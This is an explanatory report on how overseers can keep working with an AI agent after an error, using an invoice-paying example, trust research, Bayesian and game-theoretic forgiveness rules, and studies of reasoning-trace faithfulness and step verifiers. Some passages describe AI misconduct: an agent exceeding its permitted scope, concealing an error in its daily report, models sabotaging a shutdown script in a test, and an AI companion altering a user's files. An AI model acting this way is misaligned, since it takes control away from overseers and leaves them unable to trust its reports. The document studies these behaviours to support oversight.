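# How people can keep working with an AI system after it makes an error

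## Trust, errors and visible reasoning: the basic concepts

An AI system that does useful work will eventually make a mistake, and its overseer then has to decide whether to keep using it. An overseer is a person or organisation that checks the system's work and can limit or stop it. Engineers and psychologists studied this problem for decades in autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. Unlike those earlier systems, many language models write out something resembling reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can sometimes read it.

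Suppose a wholesaler gives an AI agent (a language model that can act through software) the job of reconciling invoices. The agent matches each invoice against an order and a delivery note, then pays it. Over six weeks it handles about 1,400 invoices without anyone noticing an error. Then it pays one supplier £4,200 twice, and the supplier's bookkeeper reports it. The accounts manager can stop using the agent, keep using it but watch it more closely, or carry on as before.

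### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either what the manager thinks of the agent or what she lets it do. Lee and See's much-cited review, *Trust in automation* (2004), distinguishes the two as trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. The manager trusts the agent if she believes it will pay the right supplier the right sum, and only once, and she relies on it when she lets it release payments without looking.

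A person's attitude towards a system doesn't fully determine how they use it. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude helps form an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Workload, confidence in one's own ability, perceived risk and the effort of switching the system on or off all affect the outcome. So the manager might tick "low trust" on a questionnaire the day after the double payment and still approve everything the agent sends her, because it is the end of the month and two clerks are off sick. Or she might report that she trusts it as much as ever but read every line, because the auditors arrive on Monday.

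Researchers have observed both mismatches between trust and reliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) draws on interviews and think-aloud sessions with students who called AI systems shallow and bad at mathematics but still relied on them heavily, because the systems were easy to reach and spared them the embarrassment of asking a person. Lee and See cite an experiment that found the opposite pattern, in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aid unused. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system without changing how much they trusted it.

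A study that only asks people how they feel about a system after an error therefore does not show what they will do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, go further and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. They searched for experiments that measured this directly and kept 22 papers out of 729 search results. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, so the evidence covers few people who, like the accounts manager, have years of experience with the task.

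### When trust fits the system

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse. Paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. One well-known form of disuse is algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it does better than the alternative.

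*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports the usual requirement that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust, so trust that matches trustworthiness by luck does not count. For example, a manager might reach the right level of confidence because the vendor's demonstration was slick, but then nothing would lower her confidence if the agent got worse.

Lee and See also require trust to be specific, which matters a great deal after an error. A person can trust a whole system or one of its functions, and its average performance or its performance today. Six weeks of good work on domestic invoices is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle invoices in foreign currencies, and perhaps of how well it will handle domestic ones after a software update. Likewise, a double payment need not reduce the manager's trust in the agent's work on delivery notes.

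Overreliance is the behavioural failure of accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite, rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a usually unintended consequence of excessive trust. That explanation looks incomplete, since the students above relied on the system even though they distrusted it.

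These definitions reflect a disagreement about what good reliance is. Raees and Papangelis set a demanding standard, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. If the manager approves every payment, she will be right about 1,400 times and wrong once, but she will still fail this standard because she isn't distinguishing correct payments from incorrect ones. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation can be sensible even though some outcomes will be bad. If checking an invoice takes £5 of a clerk's time, checking 1,400 of them costs £7,000, which is more than the duplicate payment, and the supplier will probably return that money. On those numbers, carrying on is defensible unless the duplicate is a sign of a problem that will recur or of a more serious one.

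### Four kinds of error

The same £4,200 could have gone out twice for quite different reasons.

The agent may have made a random slip. In that case, it normally catches duplicates but misread a digit on this run, and it would probably pay only once if it ran the same batch again. A second check on large payments deals with most slips, and there may be nothing to repair.

The agent may have a systematic defect. Suppose the supplier sends each invoice twice, by email as "INV-0412" and by post as "412", and the agent treats these as separate debts. It will repeat the error with every invoice, so the manager should hold that supplier's payments, have the matching rule corrected and search the past six weeks for duplicates that nobody reported.

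The system may have acted outside its permitted scope. Perhaps the company authorised it to prepare payments for a clerk to release, and it found a way to release this one itself. That would be a problem even if the sum had been correct, and solving it would require changes to the system's permissions, not better matching.

Or the agent may have concealed or misreported what it did, for example by writing "no exceptions" in its report for the day after the duplicate showed up in its own checks. The damage then goes well beyond the £4,200, because the manager had been using those daily reports as evidence that the other payments were fine. She now needs to check those payments against records that the agent did not write, such as bank statements.

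Rerunning the batch on a copy of the accounts helps to separate a slip from a systematic defect. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by giving a model the same task many times, at least 30 in most of their tests. They split its error into bias (the part that repeats) and variance (the part that changes from run to run), with error = bias² + variance. For the invoices, let *p* be the share of reruns in which the agent pays twice. If a double payment scores 1 and a correct one scores 0, the average squared error is *p*, the bias term is *p*², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance makes up 1 − *p* of the error. If the agent pays twice in one rerun out of 30, about 97% of its error is variance and the manager has found a slip. If it pays twice in all 30, the variance share is zero and she has found a systematic defect.

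Hägele and colleagues also claim that models' errors contain more variance the longer the models reason and, in several settings, the larger they are. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute the trend with size. They report that, on the same raw data, most conventional measures show larger models to be more consistent. They also object that a model whose answers vary isn't necessarily incoherent, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options. The distinction between repeating and non-repeating errors still holds, but a manager whose reruns give different answers should check her instructions before she blames the agent.

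Unclear instructions also bear on scope. Graham and colleagues describe a test in which models, told to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down, often sabotaged the shutdown script. Later researchers found that this behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, so the apparent defiance came mostly from poorly ranked instructions. The manager should therefore ask whether anyone ever told the agent, in terms it could act on, that a clerk must release payments. She can tighten its permissions whatever the answer. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) quotes a user whose AI companion altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. She cut it to read-only access and kept using it.

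### Ability and integrity

Psychologists who study trust between people make a coarser distinction. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) distinguish trust in someone's competence, the belief that they have the skills for the job, from trust in their integrity, the belief that they keep to principles one finds acceptable. When judging competence, observers tend to discount one poor performance, because skilled people sometimes perform badly, but they give more weight to one excellent performance, because it is hard to achieve without skill. The reverse is true of honesty. A single dishonest act counts heavily and honest acts count for little, because dishonest people also behave honestly most of the time, when it suits them or when somebody is watching.

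Slips and systematic defects are failures of ability, and concealment is a failure of integrity. Acting out of scope can be either, depending on how clear the limit was. The 1,400 good payments are strong evidence of the agent's ability but much weaker evidence of its honest reporting, because an agent that misreports only when something goes wrong would have produced the same six-week record.

It is less clear whether the human pattern should apply to software. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) applies it to chatbots, distinguishing inability or error from dishonesty or moral failure. Lee and See more carefully wrote that automation has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers. They translated integrity into "process", meaning whether the system's way of working suits the situation and the user's goals. An overseer can use "integrity" in this sense and ask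 whether the system stays within its limits and reports accurately, without taking a view on its motives.

One dishonest act is informative about a person because character is fairly stable, but a model may not have a stable character. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted the incompatible positions in the answers. Leading commercial models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, close to perfect consistency. Models that researchers had retrained on narrow bad habits, such as writing insecure code, were much less consistent, and one gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. These were short questions put to models without tools, so the result is little direct evidence about an agent that pays invoices. It does suggest that inferring a general disposition from one bad act is safer with some models than with others.

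### What the manager can read

To find out which kind of error this is, the manager wants to see how the agent came to make the second payment. She might get any of three kinds of text.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. A raw trace is the full text as the model generated it. For the disputed batch, it might contain a line such as "0412 and 412 are different numbers, treat as separate invoices", which would clearly indicate a systematic defect.

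Many products show a summary instead, which *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) defines as a provider-controlled abstraction that does not reproduce the reasoning word for word. Of the seven providers it surveyed in March 2026, four (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI) showed summaries in their user interfaces, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. It lists developers' access to Anthropic's models as "raw reasoning", but Anthropic's *extended thinking* page states that developers using Claude 4 models receive a summary. For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the thinking text by default and lets developers opt in to a summary. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, whoever runs the company's downloadable, open-weight gpt-oss models can return the raw trace along with the answer, but the models OpenAI hosts do not offer this. For the manager,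 a summary might read "checked the batch for duplicates and approved payment", which could summarise the trace fairly and still omit the one line she needed.

She could also ask the agent why it paid twice. Its reply would be an after-the-fact explanation, which is new text written after the answer. The agent may no longer have access to its original reasoning when it writes this explanation. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the models o3 and o4-mini, explains that in a conversation of several steps the system discards the reasoning after each turn and keeps the inputs and outputs. A model in that position has to reconstruct its reasoning, much as an outsider would from the ledger.

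Even the raw trace is not necessarily a record of the computation that produced the answer. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token through a large numerical calculation that does not appear in the text. The model uses earlier tokens to compute later ones, so the trace can influence the answer. But the trace can also omit what determined the answer or include steps that made no difference. Researchers call the degree to which a trace states what determined the answer its faithfulness, and they have to test models to measure it. A summary of the trace will also lack anything the trace omits, and it can leave out more.

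The manager has a duplicate payment, four possible explanations and some text that may not be reliable. Whether she has good reason to keep working with the agent depends on three questions. Can people check an AI system's reasoning well enough to find out what went wrong? How does an error affect people's trust in the system and their willingness to keep relying on it? And what rule should people follow after an error, so that the response fits the error and the agent can return to the work it does well?

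## What theory says one error should change

The accounts manager knows that her agent has paid one invoice twice, and she has to decide how much that should change her opinion of it. If she can put rough numbers on what she believed before, she can use probability theory to update her estimate of the agent's error rate. Game theorists have studied a related problem, in which two parties try to keep cooperating although either may do the wrong thing by accident, and have found some exact rules for when to forgive. Both theories rest on assumptions that an AI system only partly meets.

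### How far one error moves an estimate

The figures in the examples below are illustrative. Suppose first that a system has a fixed error rate that its overseer doesn't know. She can describe her opinion of that rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible error rates with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, each error adds 1 to *a* and each correct task adds 1 to *b*. If she starts from Beta(1, 9), she expects errors on 10% of tasks, about as firmly as if she had seen one error in ten tasks.

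After 90 correct tasks, her opinion is Beta(1, 99) and her estimate has fallen to 1.0%. One error makes it Beta(2, 99), which raises the estimate to 2/101, or about 2.0%. If the error comes after only 5 correct tasks, her estimate goes from 1/15 (6.7%) to 2/16 (12.5%). The error roughly doubles the estimate in both cases, but it adds only about 1 percentage point after 90 correct tasks, compared with about 6 after 5. For the invoice agent, which had made about 1,400 correct payments, the same starting opinion would give an estimate of 0.07% before the double payment and 0.14% after it.

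Whether to continue also depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct task gains 10 and an error loses 200. At an error rate of *q*, the average result per task is 10(1 − *q*) − 200*q*, or 10 − 210*q*, so continuing is worthwhile as long as *q* is below 10/210, about 4.8%. After the error, the overseer can still expect to gain nearly 6 per task with the long record, which justifies continuing, but to lose about 16 per task with the short one, which justifies stopping.

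Even before the error, though, the short record didn't justify leaving work unchecked, because 6.7% is also above the threshold. With this starting opinion and these stakes, one error changes the decision only if the agent has already completed roughly a dozen to thirty tasks correctly. If it has completed fewer, the overseer should already have been checking everything, and if it has completed more, she can continue to leave work unchecked.

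Stopping need not be permanent either. If she keeps the agent working but checks each result before it takes effect, so that errors do little harm, 27 correct tasks will bring the estimate for the short record below 4.8%. The estimate for the long record will return to 1.0% after 99 more correct tasks, which is more than the agent had done before the error.

All this assumes that the tasks carry the same risk and that the overseer notices every error. The invoice manager heard about the error from a supplier's bookkeeper, so there may be others that nobody has reported. If she catches only half of the errors, the true rate is about twice the rate she gets from her count.

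### When a sharp reaction is rational

Under the Beta model, abandoning a system with a long record because of one error seems unreasonable. But an overseer might reasonably believe instead that the system is either sound or broken, and that the evidence so far does not settle which.

Let a sound system err on 1% of tasks and a defective one on 30%, and let the overseer think there is a 5% chance that hers is defective. She then sees an error. The probability that the system is defective becomes

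0.05 × 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0150 / 0.0245 ≈ 61%.

The error rate she should expect on the next task rises from about 2.5% to about 19%, four times the threshold in the earlier example, so someone who stops after one error may be reasoning well.

The 5% needs a justification, however. A system that errs on 30% of tasks has practically no chance of getting 90 right in a row, so a long error-free record on similar work rules out such a defect. The sharp reaction makes sense when the defect could be new, for instance after a software update, or confined to work the record doesn't cover, such as the first batch of invoices in a foreign currency.

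Now give the overseer a reasoning trace. Suppose a trace shows a mere slip, such as a misread digit, in 90% of a sound system's errors but in only 20% of a defective system's. If she finds such a trace, the calculation becomes

0.0150 × 0.2 / (0.0150 × 0.2 + 0.0095 × 0.9) = 0.0030 / 0.01155 ≈ 26%.

If she looks and finds no sign of a slip, the probability of a defect rises to about 93% on the same figures. The trace helps her sort errors that call for different responses.

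At 26%, the expected error rate on the next task is still about 8.5%, so with the earlier stakes, even a reassuring trace does not justify an immediate return to unchecked work. But with the trace, the overseer needs only three correct tasks under supervision, instead of seven, before unchecked work is worthwhile again.

The benefit depends entirely on the gap between 90% and 20%. If a defective system writes slip-like traces as often as a sound one, the probability stays at 61%, however plausible the text. The case for transparent reasoning therefore depends on whether traces are faithful enough to differ between sound and defective systems.

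### Rules for playing with accidents

So far, this section has described the system by its error rate and assumed that it does not react to how its overseer treats it. Game theory covers partners that do react, and its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Over repeated rounds, each player can make cooperation depend on how the other has behaved, which may make mutual cooperation worthwhile for both.

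Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, use "noise level" for the probability that a player's move comes out as the opposite of the one intended. When there is noise, a player who sees a defection has to decide whether it was intentional.

The harshest rule is grim trigger, under which a player cooperates until the first defection and never again. An overseer follows it if she drops a system at its first error. If a system has a 1% error rate, its chance of completing 100 tasks without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and about half of such partnerships will have ended by task 69. The systems she drops may be no worse than the ones she keeps.

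Tit-for-tat is a milder rule. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so each defection draws one in return. When both players follow the rule, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations, each provoking the next. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that the rule's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

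The noise level hardly matters in the long run. Let *x* be the long-run share of rounds in which each player cooperates and *e* the noise level. A tit-for-tat player intends to cooperate whenever the partner has just cooperated, so the actual rate of cooperation is (1 − *e*)*x* + *e*(1 − *x*). For any noise level above zero, this equals *x* only when *x* is one half. Rarer accidents only delay the decline. Over a long enough game, all four combinations of moves become equally common and each player averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

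Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity, which need not expose the player to exploitation. In generous tit-for-tat, the player forgives a defection with some probability *g*. If *g* is too large, the partner can take advantage. Frozen Evolution's *Generous Tit for Tat*, an entry on a biology website, credits the strategy to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992).

Suppose the partner defects once, deliberately, and then goes back to cooperating. The defection earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and the partner then gets 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of 3(1 − *g*). The defection fails to pay if 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, which means that *g* can be at most 1/3. A partner who defects all the time would average 5*g* + (1 − *g*), and this stays below 3 as long as *g* is under 1/2, so the limit of 1/3 is the one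 that binds. (The derivation takes the partner to be patient and ignores further accidents.)

With 1% noise, two generous players who forgive a third of defections cooperate in about 97% of rounds, compared with 50% for two strict tit-for-tat players.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by accident accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn, and both players are cooperating again by the third round. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared contrition with generosity using tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to noise. Among players who had adapted, contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly. Unlike generosity, contrition requires the player at fault to know that its own move went wrong. For an AI agent, contrition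 would mean detecting its own error and accepting a temporary restriction.

Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) modelled temporary punishment in a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output, so they cannot tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from a member secretly overproducing. When the price falls below a set level, all the firms compete for a fixed period and then return to the agreement. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but weak demand still triggers punishments from time to time, and the firms carry them out because cheating would otherwise be profitable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a patient cheat loses 4 points over two rounds of mutual defection, twice what it gained by cheating.

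If an overseer suspends a system with a 1% error rate for the next ten tasks after each error, it still does 100 of every 110 tasks on average. She loses about 9% of its work but continues working with it. Green and Porter's model suggests that a suspension isn't wasted merely because the error turns out to have been innocent, provided that the prospect of suspension affects how the system or its developer behaves.

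### Reading a defection as an accident

These rules all forgive at a fixed rate, whatever the player knows about the partner. A player could instead apply Bayes' rule to each defection. Let *p* be the prior belief that the partner intends to cooperate and *e* the noise level. An accidental defection has probability *ep*, and a deliberate one carried out as intended has probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*). An accident is the more likely explanation when *ep* > (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − *e*.

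At 10% noise, a player needs to be more than 90% confident in the partner beforehand to read a defection as an accident, and at 1% noise, more than 99% confident. The rarer innocent errors are, the more suspicious any error looks, which is the reasoning behind the sharp reaction to a defect. Even when an accident is the more probable explanation, a 20% chance that the defection was deliberate could be reason enough to stop if the stakes are high.

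Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, simulated agents that reason in this way. The agents treat a partner's intention as hidden and its moves as noisy evidence, and learn during play how the partner tends to respond. The agents played 5,000 rounds with the payoffs above, in 30 runs at each noise level. When two such agents met, forgiveness worked at low noise but failed above roughly 10%.

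| Noise level | Belief needed to read a defection as an accident | Belief the agents had learned by round 500 | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95.4% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.7% | 60% |
| 15% | 85% | 76.1% | 25% |

The agents could still tell accidents from hostility. Even at 15% noise, a partner who meant to cooperate for five rounds would show a forgivable number of defections 97% of the time, compared with 3% for a hostile partner. The trouble started when an unlucky run of accidents led one agent to believe its partner was hostile, and it began to defect on purpose. The other agent correctly read this as deliberate and retaliated, and each such episode lowered how much cooperation both expected in future.

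Mahadew and Shock tuned their agents in preliminary runs with 5% noise. Agents that updated their model of the partner every 5 rounds cooperated in 16% of rounds, while otherwise identical agents that updated it every 50 rounds cooperated in 82%. Frequent revision magnifies the effect of a few unlucky moves. This is a reason for an overseer to review a system's standing at intervals, with a fair amount of evidence each time, although a dangerous error would need an immediate response.

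Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse to mutual inference, because cooperation did not break down suddenly when their agents played against a plain tit-for-tat partner. The contrast may be less sharp than this suggests, since mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat also fell in the tuning runs, from 63% at 10% noise to 38% at 15%. The agents also knew the true noise level, which people overseeing real systems seldom know. The 10% figure is specific to these agents and payoffs, so it isn't a suitable limit for an AI system's error rate.

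### How people play

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment on whether people forgive as they should according to these models. At Harvard, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main conditions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but saw only the partner's resulting move, so, like the simulated agents, they had to judge whether the partner had intended it.

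Players in games with noise were far more patient than players in games without it. In the conditions where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, they cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in the noise-free games. They also returned to cooperation somewhat more often after it had broken down, in 18–33% of rounds against 6–28%. About 65% of them used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28% without noise. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, which succeeded.

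Few of these players used plain tit-for-tat. The common cooperative strategies waited for a second or third defection before punishing. One popular strategy, tit-for-two-tats, punishes once after two defections in a row. In the conditions that could sustain cooperation, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

An overseer could copy this leniency by acting only after two consecutive errors. With a sound system that errs on 1% of tasks, she would react needlessly in about 1% of 100-task runs, whereas stopping at the first error would end 63% of them. But with the defective system that errs on 30% of tasks, she would wait about 14 tasks on average and let about four errors pass before acting. Leniency does little harm when each error does little harm, and the players at Harvard were risking a few cents a round.

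Those players also knew exactly how noisy the game was and that their partners were human. Experiments in which people play language models suggest that the partner's perceived identity matters. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds each against opponents described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. All three opponents were GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds when they thought they faced a person and in about 48% when they thought they faced either kind of machine. The label alone made this modest difference, but the sample was small and made up of young adults, and most of the difference came from the 15 men.

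Jiang and colleagues also report that participants showed more tolerance in restoring trust with the supposed human than with the declared language model (0.44 against 0.36 on their measure). This result is hard to interpret because the measure reflects how many cooperative moves the opponent made before cooperation resumed. A higher score could mean that participants accepted these moves more readily, or that they needed more of them.

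Other researchers have found the same reluctance and call it the machine penalty. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites work in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. It also cites a 2018 experiment in which giving a machine some pre-programmed phrases roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to the level found between humans.

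Their own experiment tests whether free conversation has this effect. Each of the 234 participants played seven repeated games, in which every round had an 80% chance of leading to another. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0. Three groups knew they were playing GPT-5.2. One had no chat, one chatted once before each game, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group played other participants and chatted before every round.

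Without chat, participants cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting every round raised it to 85%. Participants who chatted every round with a human partner cooperated in 76% of rounds. The model's 8-point advantage was borderline significant, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the machine penalty disappears once people can talk to the machine.

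Half of that conclusion is well supported, since people who could talk showed no sign of a penalty. It's less clear that talking removed one, because the experiment had no group in which humans played humans without chat and so never showed that a penalty existed in this game. The nearest comparison suggests it didn't. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people without chat cooperated with other people in only 26% of rounds, though that game had 10% noise and this one had none. The groups also played in different places, with the no-chat and human-partner groups at a laboratory in Birmingham and the other two in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect this to matter, and an effect of 35 points is too large for location alone to explain.

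The result most relevant to oversight is that when cooperation with the model failed, the human had usually defected first, in 82% of cases with one chat and in over 95% without chat. The model opened cooperatively and mostly kept to the rule it had stated. That may be why one conversation was enough, as there was little left to repair.

The model also punished defections more harshly than people did. Without chat, it punished nearly every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it kept punishing until the game ended. People often didn't punish a defection at all. Speakers who had threatened to punish a defection did so only half the time when their partner defected, whereas speakers kept at least 94% of their conditional promises to cooperate.

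Neither experiment with a language model included accidental moves, so every defection that participants saw was a move the model had selected. These experiments show how willing people are to cooperate with a machine, and something about how they respond when it defects. Experiments on trust in AI advice more directly address how people respond when a machine makes a mistake.

### How far an AI system resembles a player

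Much of the game theory assumes that the partner can gain by defecting, but the invoice agent gained nothing by paying £4,200 twice. If it misread a digit, a threat of suspension will not make it read more carefully, and a suspension is mainly for preventing further losses while somebody looks for the cause.

Deterrence also requires a partner that can learn from the consequences of its errors. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, participants played each game with a new instance of the model, which had no memory of earlier games. An agent that starts every session in the same state cannot learn from a past suspension unless someone changes its instructions, its stored notes or the model itself. The vendor can learn from the suspension, so the incentive may work better on the vendor than on the agent.

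Mahadew and Shock repeated their simulations in a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player the highest payoff and nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. Most of the benefit of inferring intentions disappeared, and so did the sudden collapse at higher noise. An overseer whose AI system has no stake in the error is in a position more like the stag hunt, so she needs to know less about what the system intended and more about whether it will repeat the error. The strategic analysis, including its limit on generosity, applies again if the system behaves differently when watched or conceals what it has done. A rule that reliably overlooks errors may then lead to more of them.

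An overseer also has options that a player in a prisoner's dilemma lacks. She can rerun the task, whereas a player has to guess from a few moves. She can narrow the system's permissions instead of choosing between full cooperation and none. Restricting an invoice agent also does not normally provoke retaliation. The spiral in Mahadew and Shock's simulations requires two parties that revise their opinions of each other, so it is a more plausible danger between AI agents.

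She or, more often, the developer can also modify the system, but it is easy to misjudge the result. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) changed the internal state of a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, while it played simple games. They measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between forgiving and unforgiving answers, then added a multiple of that difference to its activity as it generated new text. Another language model rated the altered answers as more forgiving, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In one game, it wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence while sending its partner less money. The study tested one small model in one-shot games, but it gives a reason to test any repair by what the system does afterwards.

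What an overseer should infer from one error depends most on whether the system runs as multiple copies. A company that employs 50 clerks can usually treat one clerk's mistake as information about that clerk. If it runs 50 copies of the same model with the same instructions, they all share any defect. In the earlier example, one error raised the probability of a defect from 5% to 61%. That probability now applies to all 50 copies, so if each does one more task, the expected number of errors rises from about 1 to about 9. Giving the work to a different copy would not reduce the risk.

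Evidence also accumulates across copies. If the other 49 have each just completed a similar task correctly, the probability of a defect that causes errors on 30% of such tasks falls to less than one in a million. Comparing copies is therefore one of the quickest ways to tell a slip from a systematic defect, but only if their tasks would have triggered the same defect.

Copies of a model share its systematic defects, so they can check each other only for random slips. Suppose three copies process each invoice, each slips independently on 1% of them, and the company follows the majority. The majority will then be wrong on about 0.03% of invoices. But if the model treats "INV-0412" and "412" as different debts, all three copies will approve paying the same debt twice. To catch that mistake, the company needs a check that does not share the defect, such as a different model, a fixed rule that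 compares amounts and dates, or a clerk.

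## Tests on models: can their written reasoning be checked and believed?

The manager can apply an independent check to the finished payment or to each step of the reasoning behind it. Checking each step helps most with long reasoning, because small error rates compound. If an answer depends on 50 steps and each is right 99% of the time, all 50 will be right only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If a checker catches 90% of the wrong steps and somebody corrects them, each step will be right 99.9% of the time, and all 50 will be right about 95% of the time.

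This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every correction works and that the checker never flags a correct step. In practice, errors often depend on one another. Once the invoice agent treats "INV-0412" and "412" as separate debts, all its later steps can follow correctly from that false premise.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. Most step checkers test whether each step follows from the text before it, so they may miss the bad step and flag a later one. The paper proves that no checker limited to the preceding text can always find the earliest point at which an inconsistency is detectable. Its method also tests whether each step supports the next. Where the two tests disagree, it breaks the passage into smaller steps before looking for the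 source. If a checker flags a step in the agent's trace, the manager should therefore read backwards from there before correcting anything.

### Rewarding correct steps

Developers can check a model's individual reasoning steps during training. Process supervision rewards a model for correct steps, while outcome supervision rewards it only for a correct final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, compared the two on grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Rewarding only answers produced about as many correct answers with less labelling, but left more mistakes in the working. With step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, they cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

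In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI moved to harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps and used them to train a verifier, a model that scores reasoning. Given 1,860 attempted solutions to each problem, the verifier selected a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

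In this method, people judge the steps during training and a verifier model learns to imitate their judgement, so it will probably miss whatever they missed. Human labels are also expensive, and cheaper substitutes can measure the wrong thing. For example, a verifier trained only on final answers learns how useful a step is for reaching the right answer. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* that such a verifier can reward a step that is useful but false.

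In Kim and colleagues' method, a model labels each reasoning step "true" or "false" by searching for the combination of labels that best fits the known correct answer. With small open models, this labelled 91–96% of steps correctly in artificial logic puzzles but only 61–75% in grade-school mathematics. An overseer seldom knows the correct answer in advance, so they also trained a model to label steps without it.

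*ProcessBench*, a widely used test, asks a verifier to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Verifiers are graded by F1 score, the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed solutions and their accuracy on correct ones (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026), so a verifier that approves every solution scores zero. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on automatically generated labels scored very low on this test, and the best-scoring verifier was trained with large-scale supervision of steps.

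Good scores on *ProcessBench* don't carry over to harder material. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours judging 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models of the time wrote for recent competition problems. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong, including steps that relied on an earlier mistake. A specialised verifier that had scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* scored 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.

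Pandit and colleagues publish two averages for each verifier, which imply what share of wrong steps it caught and what share of correct steps it flagged as wrong. The last column below applies those rates to the 50-step example, assuming that someone fixes every error caught and that false alarms do no harm.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy on steps | Wrong steps caught (implied) | Correct steps flagged (implied) | 50-step chains right throughout |
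|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 14% | 2% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 44% | 3% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.2% | 57% | 7% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 79% | 6% | 90% |

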